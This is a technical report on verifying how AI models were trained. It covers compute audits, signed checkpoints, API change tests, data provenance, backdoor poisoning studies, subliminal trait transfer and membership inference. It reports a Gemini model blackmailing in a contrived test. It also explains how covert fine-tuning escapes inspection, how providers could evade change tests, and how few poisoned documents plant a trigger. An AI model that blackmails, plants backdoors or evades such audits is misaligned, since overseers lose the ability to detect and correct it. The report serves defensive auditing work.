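| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 15 trillion tokens | 60,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time on one NVIDIA H100 chip | About 200 years | About 7 hours |
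| Share of one month on 10,000 such chips | 24% | 0.0001% |

The fine-tune takes four millionths as much computing as the pretraining. (The times assume the chip's theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Shavit also uses. Real training is slower.)

If inspectors can account for 99.9% of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, 7,200 remain unexplained. The pretraining run needs 1.75 million, so the inspectors can rule it out. But 7,200 chip-hours are enough to run the fine-tune about 1,000 times. Even accounting for 99.9999% would leave enough to run it once.

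Inspecting chips at random has the same limitation. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 770 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run on the scale of 10²⁵ operations. In that calculation, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. A seven-hour fine-tune on one chip would have a 3% chance of leaving any snapshot, and the inspectors would have less than a 1% chance of picking that chip, so the combined chance of detection is about 0.02%.

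Later work hasn't removed this limitation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model as a known way to build a highly capable model while staying below legal limits on training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites will make even large runs harder to rule out.

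Controlling copies of the weights may work better than counting chip-hours, since nobody can fine-tune a model without its weights. If a developer decrypts secret weights only inside attested machines, an intruder has to break into one of those machines before training can start. This doesn't help with a base model that anyone can download.

The snapshots could be more useful after training than during it. Shavit suggests that chips could also save the weights of models they are serving to users. An altered agent running on 100 chips for a month would leave about 300 snapshots, even if its training left none.

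### Insiders and intruders

Banerjee and Aarne wrote their *AI Integrity* report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One attack that concerns them is the model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned copy separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defense. A signature shows which key approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. They also recommend that developers:

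- store datasets and logs on media that allow writing only once, and regularly hash the datasets again;
- require more than one person to approve changes to datasets, data filters and models in production;
- have someone independently check that the deployed model matches an authorized checkpoint;
- log who approved each deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave;
- plant known malicious samples to check that the data filters still catch them.

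Under these rules, one engineer at the contract vendor could not secretly install the altered copy, because a second person would find that its hash didn't match the signed one. Two engineers working together, or an executive with authority to override the rules, could still do it. Giving one of the required keys to someone outside the company would help against both.

Chaining a signed log's entries together by hash exposes a deleted or altered entry, but it doesn't reveal training that nobody logged. The log is much stronger evidence if the system releases the key that decrypts the weights only after recording a request for it. Anyone doing undeclared training would then have to leave an entry in the log or break into the system.

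These safeguards have costs. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of them slow down work enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore want the US government to help. Their recommendations include mock attacks on AI companies by intelligence agencies and private security firms, voluntary security standards, a center for sharing information about threats, and new research programs. The standards would have three levels. The lowest should withstand an attack by about ten professionals with a budget of $1 million, and the highest a government operation with 1,000 people, several years and almost $1 billion. They say the highest level depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. A company that reached only the lowest level could still reasonably claim protection against a lone disgruntled employee, probably a more common threat than a large government operation.

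### Checking which model is running

The most direct way to check that a deployed model is the audited one is to hash the weights on the serving machine and compare the result with the hash of the audited weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, a dishonest operator could hash the audited file and serve a different one.

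Attested serving deals with changes made after the audit. A program in an enclave loads the weights, hashes them and answers requests. The customer checks the signed measurement before sending any data. The hash must also cover every adapter. Banerjee and Aarne want the system prompt included too, since a malicious one could contain the trigger for a backdoor.

Ansari found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, which cover much more than identity checks. None was adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to cheat.

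Few customers can check a hash today, so researchers have developed tests that use only the model's answers. Some identify which model from a list of candidates is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes one called LLMmap, which distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. Its designers chose questions whose answers change little when someone modifies a model slightly, so LLMmap would be a poor test for covert fine-tuning.

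*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for small changes in a model or the system that runs it. The test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over ten requests at each of two times and compares the averages. If the averages for three tokens differ by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06, the test score is the mean difference, 0.03. The software then repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups. If the shuffled groups rarely differ by as much as 0.03, the model or system has probably changed.

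They compared this test with two older ones on 290 slightly modified versions of five open models. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a modified model gets a higher test score than an unmodified one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the test compares | Accuracy | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
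| Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The new test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was much harder to detect with any of the three tests, because it changed the weights less. In one model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one ordinary step. The training used a very small step size, so an adapter strong enough to plant a reliable behavior might be easier to detect, but these results don't establish that.

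Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. The test can't distinguish fine-tuning from new hardware or software, so none of the 37 changes is by itself evidence of covert training.

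In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a test that needs only a model's output tokens, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. With randomness set to the minimum, even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. To find such prompts, the tester sends each random input three times and keeps those that produce different replies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial models. The team tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier token-only tests.

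A provider could try to recognize the test prompts and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns about this evasion and proposes a test, for models with public weights, that is meant to resist it. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of text generated at different times and suggests that developers share the samples through community observatories. Sharing would split the cost of testing among developers, and a provider would probably find it harder to recognize tests sent from many accounts.

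A change test also needs a trustworthy starting point. If the vendor installed the altered copy before the first measurement, the test would find no change. An auditor who has the certified weights can avoid this by running them independently and comparing their replies with the product's. Some differences will come from the serving system, which can alter replies even when the hash of the weights is correct. In 2025, for instance, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

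### Agents that keep learning

Cursor's training on user interactions could produce a new version of Composer every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, each with its own hash. Other developers may train a new adapter for each customer, and an audit of the base model would not cover those adapters.

Many of the checks on training records, including Choi and colleagues' seed and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' commitment, also require the complete dataset before training starts. No such dataset exists for an agent that learns from its users, because its training data will include questions they haven't asked yet.

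The trainer can instead commit to each batch just before training on it, but this leaves more freedom than a single commitment before the whole run. A dishonest trainer could privately try 100 possible batches and commit only to the one that moves the model in the desired direction, and every entry in the record would still be true. To prevent this, the trainer could declare in advance which sessions qualify and let software choose among them using random numbers that the trainer and auditor generate together. A device like Cankaya and colleagues' could hash the sessions as they arrive, making them harder to invent later.

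Genuine sessions can still be harmful training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who get a model to produce biased answers and then give them a thumbs-up, so that the developer's own training reinforces the bias.

For each update, the log should contain at least:

- hashes of the weights before and after, including any adapter;
- a commitment to the data, with its sources, arrival times and permissions;
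- the scoring code, settings and random seeds;
- who approved the update, and when and where it went into use.

The developer can check hashes and attestation for every release, since this is automatic and takes little computation. Auditors would have to replay a random sample of the updates and run thorough behavioral tests less often. At 2 terabytes per checkpoint, saving every version of a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would take about 3.5 petabytes a year. Adapters are so small that a developer could easily keep them all.

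Change tests remain useful if the auditor compares their alarms with the release log. Any alarm that doesn't match a declared update needs an explanation. The auditor should also compare each version with the last one that was fully audited. Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints by comparing each day's replies with the previous day's, which works for sudden changes but could miss a series of small ones that add up.

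Stored memory needs its own log, since hashes of the weights don't cover it. For each note, the log should contain the text, the time and the source, such as a user's instruction or a web page. An auditor can then run the agent with and without its stored notes. If an unwanted behavior disappears without them, the notes probably caused it, and deleting them may be enough. But if the developer has since trained the agent on the notes, deleting them won't undo their effect.

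## Authorized data that is itself contaminated

Even if the contract vendor proves that its agent learned only from the 10,000 approved contracts, the contracts themselves can be a problem in at least three ways. Some may be harmless as text but carry a license that forbids training, or name people who never consented. A supplier may have secretly added a few contracts written to plant a backdoor. Or another AI model may have written some of the contracts, and training on them may pass on one of that model's tendencies even though they all read like normal contracts.

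Data can also teach a model something that nobody put there on purpose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn accidental patterns from fine-tuning data, such as a link between the format of a question and the right answer. A model may then reject a true statement because of how the user phrased the question. Developers often don't see these patterns in their own data.

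### Licenses that nobody checked

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, October 2023), a large public audit, found that websites often list the wrong license for a dataset, or none at all. It covered 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which together contain 1,858 datasets. Annotators looked for a license that the creators had attached to the data itself, then compared it with the license shown on three websites where developers find datasets.

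| Website | No license listed | Same category of use as in the audit | More permissive than in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

Many of the mismatches were missing licenses, but listed licenses were unreliable too. Hugging Face listed a license for 569 of the datasets, and the auditors put 309 of these (54%) in a different category. They think contributors often mistake the license on a project's code for a license on its data. The audit reduced the share of datasets without a known license to about 30%.

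These figures are three years old and cover only fine-tuning text, so they don't measure today's error rate. But they show that proving every item carries an approved license code may establish little if the codes came from a website. Even the audit recorded only what the creators claimed, and many creators had compiled text that other people wrote.

A dataset's name is an equally poor guide to its content. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* describes how LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, turned out in December 2023 to include links to child abuse imagery, which meant that developers who had approved the dataset by name had also approved those links.

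### A few hundred planted documents

An attacker needs few documents to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. If the attack works, the model writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, then produces gibberish.

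The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, large models are easier targets, because a bigger scrape of the web offers more places to hide 250 documents. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

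Reading a sample of the data would rarely reveal the 250 contaminated documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set contains 260 million documents, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250. A program can scan every document and would probably detect gibberish, but it might miss plausible code with a subtle security hole.

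Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The contract vendor therefore can't rely on clean contracts to dilute a few poisoned ones.

The experiments tested simple behaviors, such as producing gibberish and switching from English to German. They don't establish that 250 documents could teach an agent to judge when to act for a secret principal. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. Poisoned data is still a practical danger to agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November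 2026) warns that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

Training data can pass on a behavior even when, unlike planted documents, they contain neither a trigger nor the behavior itself. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the original experiment. The researchers told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers, which had learned to behave harmfully in general, also passed that on through numbers.

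A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. A number puzzle has the inputs 1 and 1. A question about owls has the inputs 0 and 1, and a higher output for that question means greater fondness for owls.

| | Weights | Answer to the puzzle | Answer about owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 and 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Teacher, altered to like owls | 2 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
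| Student from the same base, after one step | 2.2 and 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Student from another base, before training | 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 |
| The same student, after one step | 3.8 and 4.8 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

Both students train on the teacher's answer to the puzzle, which is 8. The first student's answer is too low by 1, so with a step size of 0.1, the training rule from earlier raises both weights by 0.2. This strengthens the student's preference for owls, even though it trained on no questions about them. The second student's answer is too high by 1, so the same example weakens its preference for owls.

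The first student moves toward the teacher because they differ only by the alteration, so any disagreement between them comes from it. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its topic, moves a student with the same base toward the teacher. The theorem covers a single step, so it doesn't guarantee that the trait will show in the student's behavior after thousands of steps.

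Gisler and colleagues made the filtering much stricter. Their teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and they discarded any paraphrase that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness. Training on the rest still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The preference for wolves and elephants rose by only two or three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

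### How fragile is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. In experiments with open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system message. One student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with the same system message used in training, but in 13% without a system message. The untrained model named wolves 9% of the time.

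This is reassuring for developers who train all the weights, but less so for the many who fine-tune with LoRA and keep the same system message in their product. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) also reports models that showed no sign of the trait after standard training but picked it up under a different training method. A dataset that proved harmless in one training run may therefore cause problems in another.

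The shared base is also less necessary than the first experiments suggested. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report a trait that passed between model families and survived all 11 defenses they applied to the data.

Filters work by removing bad items, so they have trouble when every item carries a little of the trait. Having another model rewrite the data is also unreliable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that student models still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many tests. Something similar may already affect commercial models. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* examined a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. It attributes the model's confusion about dates, and its blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher model that generated the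 fine-tuning data.

The best precaution is probably to record which model generated each synthetic example and to test that model for unwanted traits. Synthetic data were already common in 2023, when they made up about 45% of the datasets that Mahari and colleagues classed as noncommercial or academic-only.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Testing the teacher works only if the tester thinks to check for the right trait. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, tries to read the trait from the dataset instead. Without changing the model's weights, it puts a block of adjustable numbers where the system message would go and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset well. It then has the model put these numbers into words and keeps the wording that makes the dataset most probable. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, 18 of 20 runs produced a message that named the right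 animal, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change in the weights that is nearly equal every time. Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction, and by 2, 8 and 8 in another. The second movement is larger, averaging 6 against 1, but it varies far more. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the first direction and 0.75 for the second. The first is more likely to reflect a trait that the teacher passes on regardless of the task, while the second probably reflects skills that only some of the tasks need.

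In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method recovered animal preferences without any information about them. Strengthening the change made the model bring up the animal in unrelated conversations, so a person could identify the trait. However, the calculation always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so somebody has to check what that direction does.

SALVE suits a customer who has received one suspicious dataset. Egan and colleagues' method needs several datasets from the same teacher, which the developer can usually generate but a customer often can't. Animal preferences are probably easier to find than a loyalty that appears only under narrow conditions.

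### Tracing a behavior back to the data

If somebody has already noticed an unwanted behavior, an auditor with the training data can search it for the cause. The simplest approach is to look for the model's own words, as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does by matching a model's output against trillions of tokens of training text. OLMoTrace is easy to defeat because it needs exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

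Data attribution tries to estimate what each training item did to the model. A common form, the influence function, scores an item z as

influence(z) = b · H⁻¹t(z),

where t(z) is the direction in which training on the item pushes the weights, b is the direction that would strengthen the behavior, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sensitive the training loss is to each change. A high score predicts that the behavior would weaken if the developer removed the item and retrained.

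*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such scores work by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so that the documents that taught each fact were known. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact was stated in one document, but less than 10% when each was stated in 50 documents in different words. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question brought its success close to zero. This is discouraging for anyone looking for planted documents, since an attacker would use many that teach the same thing.

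Yu and colleagues found two causes. The methods average over a whole document, although only a few words contain the fact, and they give little weight to words the model has learned well. If the model predicts a word with probability p, the usual formula multiplies that word's contribution by 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth as much. Removing this factor and averaging only the highest-scoring words raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points. Ordinary keyword search also did well because the invented names were distinctive.

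### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct check on an attribution is to remove the suspect items, retrain and see whether the behavior changes. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuning had made the model give harmful answers on other subjects too.

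| What they removed | Share of harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |

The scores contain information, since removing different fifths of the data had opposite effects. But removing the worst fifth left most of the problem, because every example was bad advice and the remaining examples were enough to teach the behavior. Training on only 5% of the examples produced about as many harmful answers as training on all of them.

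Filtering worked better when most of the data was good. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2 to 3% were toxic. This raised the model's harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. When they trained on only the 5% of the data that a fast filter rated safest, the score was 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. The filter compares each example with a pattern of internal activity associated with harmful behavior. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with nearly 20 minutes for influence functions.

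Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a similar success with OLMo 2 7B, an open model that began complying with some harmful requests during preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others. Removing the examples the method flagged and retraining significantly reduced the problem. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic also found that certain datasets had caused its commercial model Claude to repeat details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI as if they were true.

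*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives reason not to generalize from these cases. It tested many attribution methods on ordinary fine-tuning data, and for most behaviors none did better than removing items at random. One behavior was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less often. Attribution seems to work when a small, distinctive part of the data causes a behavior, and to fail when the behavior has many sources or was largely present before fine-tuning.

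For the same reason, a supplier may still have supplied poisoned data even if the backdoor survives retraining without its contracts. If two suppliers each delivered enough poisoned contracts to plant a backdoor, removing either one's contracts would leave the backdoor in place. The vendor would have to remove both suppliers' contracts or train on each supplier's contracts separately. It would also have to repeat each run several times, since results vary by chance. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, which is practical for a small fine-tune but hardly for pretraining. All of these tests rely on measuring a known behavior, so none can find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed.

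### What the law requires developers to disclose

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data publicly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data on their websites.

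| What an audit would need | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Every source | Large public datasets by name, and the most heavily scraped websites | Sources or owners of the datasets, in general terms |
| The number of items | Broad ranges | General ranges |
| The license for each item | Not required | Only whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| The model that wrote synthetic data | Its name, if it is on the market | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |
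| The data, or a hash of it | Not required | Not required |

The EU's question about synthetic data is the most useful for finding inherited traits, because an outsider can learn from the answer which model to test. However, the contract vendor would probably not have to answer it, because its fine-tune used far less compute than the threshold in the European guidelines. California's law is broader here because it also covers fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does.

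Neither summary would let an outsider find 250 planted documents, or even confirm that the list of sources is complete. To do either, an auditor would need access to the data, a hash that ties the data to the training run, and a record of where each item came from. Developers could share these confidentially with an auditor, but neither law requires this.

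## Detecting what a finished model learned from

An outsider without the training data or a record of the training run can still test the finished model. Training improves a model's predictions of its training text, and some of that improvement remains in the weights. Testing for it can show that a model learned from a particular document, a leaked test or another company's model, but can rarely rule this out.

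### Guessing from the loss

Membership inference usually starts from the loss, which is low when a model predicts a text well. In the simplest version, an auditor sets a threshold of, say, 3.0 and flags every text with a lower loss. If the contract vendor's agent has a loss of 2.95 on one of the 300 private emails, the auditor concludes that the vendor trained on it. But some text is easy for any model to predict. A standard confidentiality clause might have a loss of 1.5 in an agent that was never trained on it, and the auditor would flag that too.

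To distinguish memorized text from text that is easy to predict, investigators usually compare the suspect model with a reference model that didn't train on the text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a text both models predict well is easy, while one that only the suspect model predicts well was probably memorized.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger version called LiRA, in which the auditor trains many models, some with the item and some without. Suppose losses are around 3.2 for the models trained without the email and around 2.9 for those trained with it, and both groups typically vary by 0.1. The agent's loss of 2.95 is then about 20 times as likely if the vendor used the email as if it didn't.

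Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge these tests by the share of training items they find (the true-positive rate) when they wrongly flag at most 0.1% of other items (the false-positive rate), rather than by average accuracy. False positives matter because most documents an auditor checks were not used in training. If the auditor checks 10,000 documents and the vendor trained on 100 of them, a test that finds 20% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 20 documents correctly and 99 incorrectly.

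*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for existing tests that limits the expected share of flagged items that were not in the training data. An auditor could trust the resulting list more, but it may be very short if the underlying test is weak.

### How well it works on language models

The strongest membership inference tests require training many models for comparison, so few researchers had tried them on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. For most experiments they used 128 comparison models, each trained on a random half of a pool of web text, so that every text was in the training data of some models but not others.

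They report results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen other item. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model size (weights) | Times the model saw each item | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 2 | 0.744 |
| 85 million | 1 | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 1 | 0.683 |
| 140 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.553 |

No model that saw each item once under typical training conditions reached an AUC of 0.7. Even among the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data for the 140-million-weight model, 287 were not. A second pass through the data raised the AUC for the smallest model in the table but didn't help much at low false-positive rates, where an accuser most needs the test to work.

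A text that a model saw only once in training is hard to detect in the finished model. Loss on a text drops briefly after the model trains on it, and Choi and colleagues used this drop to check training segments, but it has mostly faded by the time an outsider gets the model. The remaining effect can be smaller than the differences between two runs on the same data. For many training items, the chance that a test correctly identified them as training data was close to one half, and the result could change with the order of the batches. Longer items and items from late in the run were easier to identify.

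Hayes and colleagues intended their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. It is unclear how these results extend to current agents. Kimi K2.5 is about 1,000 times the size of their largest model, and nobody could afford to train 128 models like it for a test. Larger models were easier to test when the amount of training data stayed the same, but there was no consistent trend when the data grew with the model, as it usually does.

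Fine-tuning data is easier to detect because the dataset is smaller, the model often sees it several times, and the base model can serve as the reference. The method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.826 on six datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. Methods without a reference model scored about 0.6. The new method found 19.8% of the training items in one dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 2.6% in another at 0.1%. Even with these improvements, the test would miss most of the vendor's emails.

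### Why a membership test cannot prove training

A data owner who accuses a developer of training on their data needs to show that the test they used has a low false-positive rate. This rate is the chance that the test would flag an item if the developer had trained the same model without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the owner can't show this for a commercial model. To measure the rate, the owner would have to train such models without the item, which requires the rest of the training data, the developer's methods and a great deal of computing power.

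Another way researchers have tried to estimate the test's false positive rate is to run it on articles published after the model's training ended. A low rate on these articles doesn't show that the test is reliable, because they mention newer events and the model may predict them worse for that reason alone. Hayes and colleagues note that several methods with an AUC of about 0.8 owed their success to such differences, and that current methods often barely beat guessing in controlled comparisons.

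Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem. But this works only for articles from that short period. The developer may also have scraped the site a year earlier or kept updating the model after the official date.

Unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, even though the developer can't have trained on them, because publishing a text influences other text that the model learns from. Zhang and colleagues give an imaginary example in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so the book could equally have been about Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still predict the Harry Potter version better, since it has trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

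Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that closely resemble a training item. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court, and the developer replying that it also flags similar records that were not in the training data. If two leases differ only in the tenant's name, a test might show that the vendor trained on leases of this kind, but not which one it used.

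The objection is strong against an outsider testing a large commercial model, but weaker when the developer cooperates and the training run is small. An auditor with the vendor's 10,000 contracts could repeat the fine-tune 20 times with a disputed email and 20 times without it, and measure the false-positive rate directly. But the same auditor could also replay the declared training and compare the resulting weights with the finished model's, which is better evidence.

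### Marker texts chosen at random

The data owner can avoid the problem by preparing before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random string to each document, such as a nine-digit identifier in a part of a web page that readers don't see. The owner picks the string uniformly at random from a list and keeps the other strings secret. To test a model, the owner ranks all the strings by the model's loss. If the model never learned from the marked text, the planted string is equally likely to land at any rank.

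Suppose the list has 1,000 strings and the planted one has the lowest loss. If the model had never trained on the planted string, that string would rank first with probability 1/1,000, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, is 0.001. If the string ranks fifth, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The calculation requires no other models and no knowledge of the developer's data. Because the owner chose the planted string at random, the p-value is valid even if the model predicts some digit patterns better than others.

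The probability that the developer is innocent depends on the owner's prior suspicion and on how often a trained model would rank the string first, so the p-value alone does not give it. If the owner initially saw a 5% chance that the model had learned from the text, and a model trained on it would have a 50% chance of ranking its string first, then a first place should make the owner about 96% sure that the model learned from the text. An owner who marks 200 articles has an 18% chance of getting at least one first place by luck, so reporting only the best result would be misleading.

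Many markers together can reveal an effect too weak to see in one. If an owner plants 20 markers and compares each with one alternative, a model that was not trained on the markers should assign a higher probability to the planted string in about ten of the comparisons. It would do so in 17 or more only about 0.13% of the time.

The method requires the owner to be able to prove that they chose the string at random and before publication. A published commitment to the list and the chosen string would prove this. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. Even then, a positive result shows only that the model learned from the marked text or a copy, which may have come from a third party. A developer can also remove markers by deleting hidden text or rewriting documents.

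Watermarks are harder to delete because they run through the whole text. The writer's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favors the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up some of the preference, and anyone with the key can test for it. Zhang and colleagues report that the test can detect training on watermarked text with high confidence when that text makes up as little as 5% of the training set. That would be a huge share of a pretraining set, but a supplier might easily provide 5% of a fine-tuning set.

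An owner who didn't plant anything can try to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Success is strong evidence that the model trained on the passage, because a model is very unlikely to produce 50 particular words in a row by chance if the prompt doesn't give them away. But success is rare for text that a model saw only once. Of the 1,000 items that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, and they couldn't extract any of them. They estimate that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

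### Leaked benchmarks

The ranking test also works for some benchmarks without any planted text, because the order of the questions can serve as the marker. Suppose a benchmark lists 500 questions in random order. A model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which. An auditor computes the model's loss on the file as published and on 999 random reorderings. If the published order has the lowest loss, the p-value is again 0.001.

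This test separates leakage from ability. A very capable model may answer every question easily, but it should not assign a higher probability to one arbitrary order of the questions unless it has seen that order. The test works only if the benchmark's makers did not sort the questions by topic or difficulty, since any good model might assign a higher probability to a sensible order.

A developer can defeat the test by shuffling the questions before training, or by training on paraphrases or translations. The test would also miss individual questions leaked through discussion forums, because the model would not assign the published order a higher probability. The test is therefore good at catching carelessness, such as a scrape that picked up the whole file, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer deliberately trained on altered questions to raise a score.

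### Which model it came from

A completeness claim includes the declared starting point, and a finished model gives much better evidence of which model it was built from than of which documents it was trained on. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether two models began from separate random starting weights. The tests require the weights of both models.

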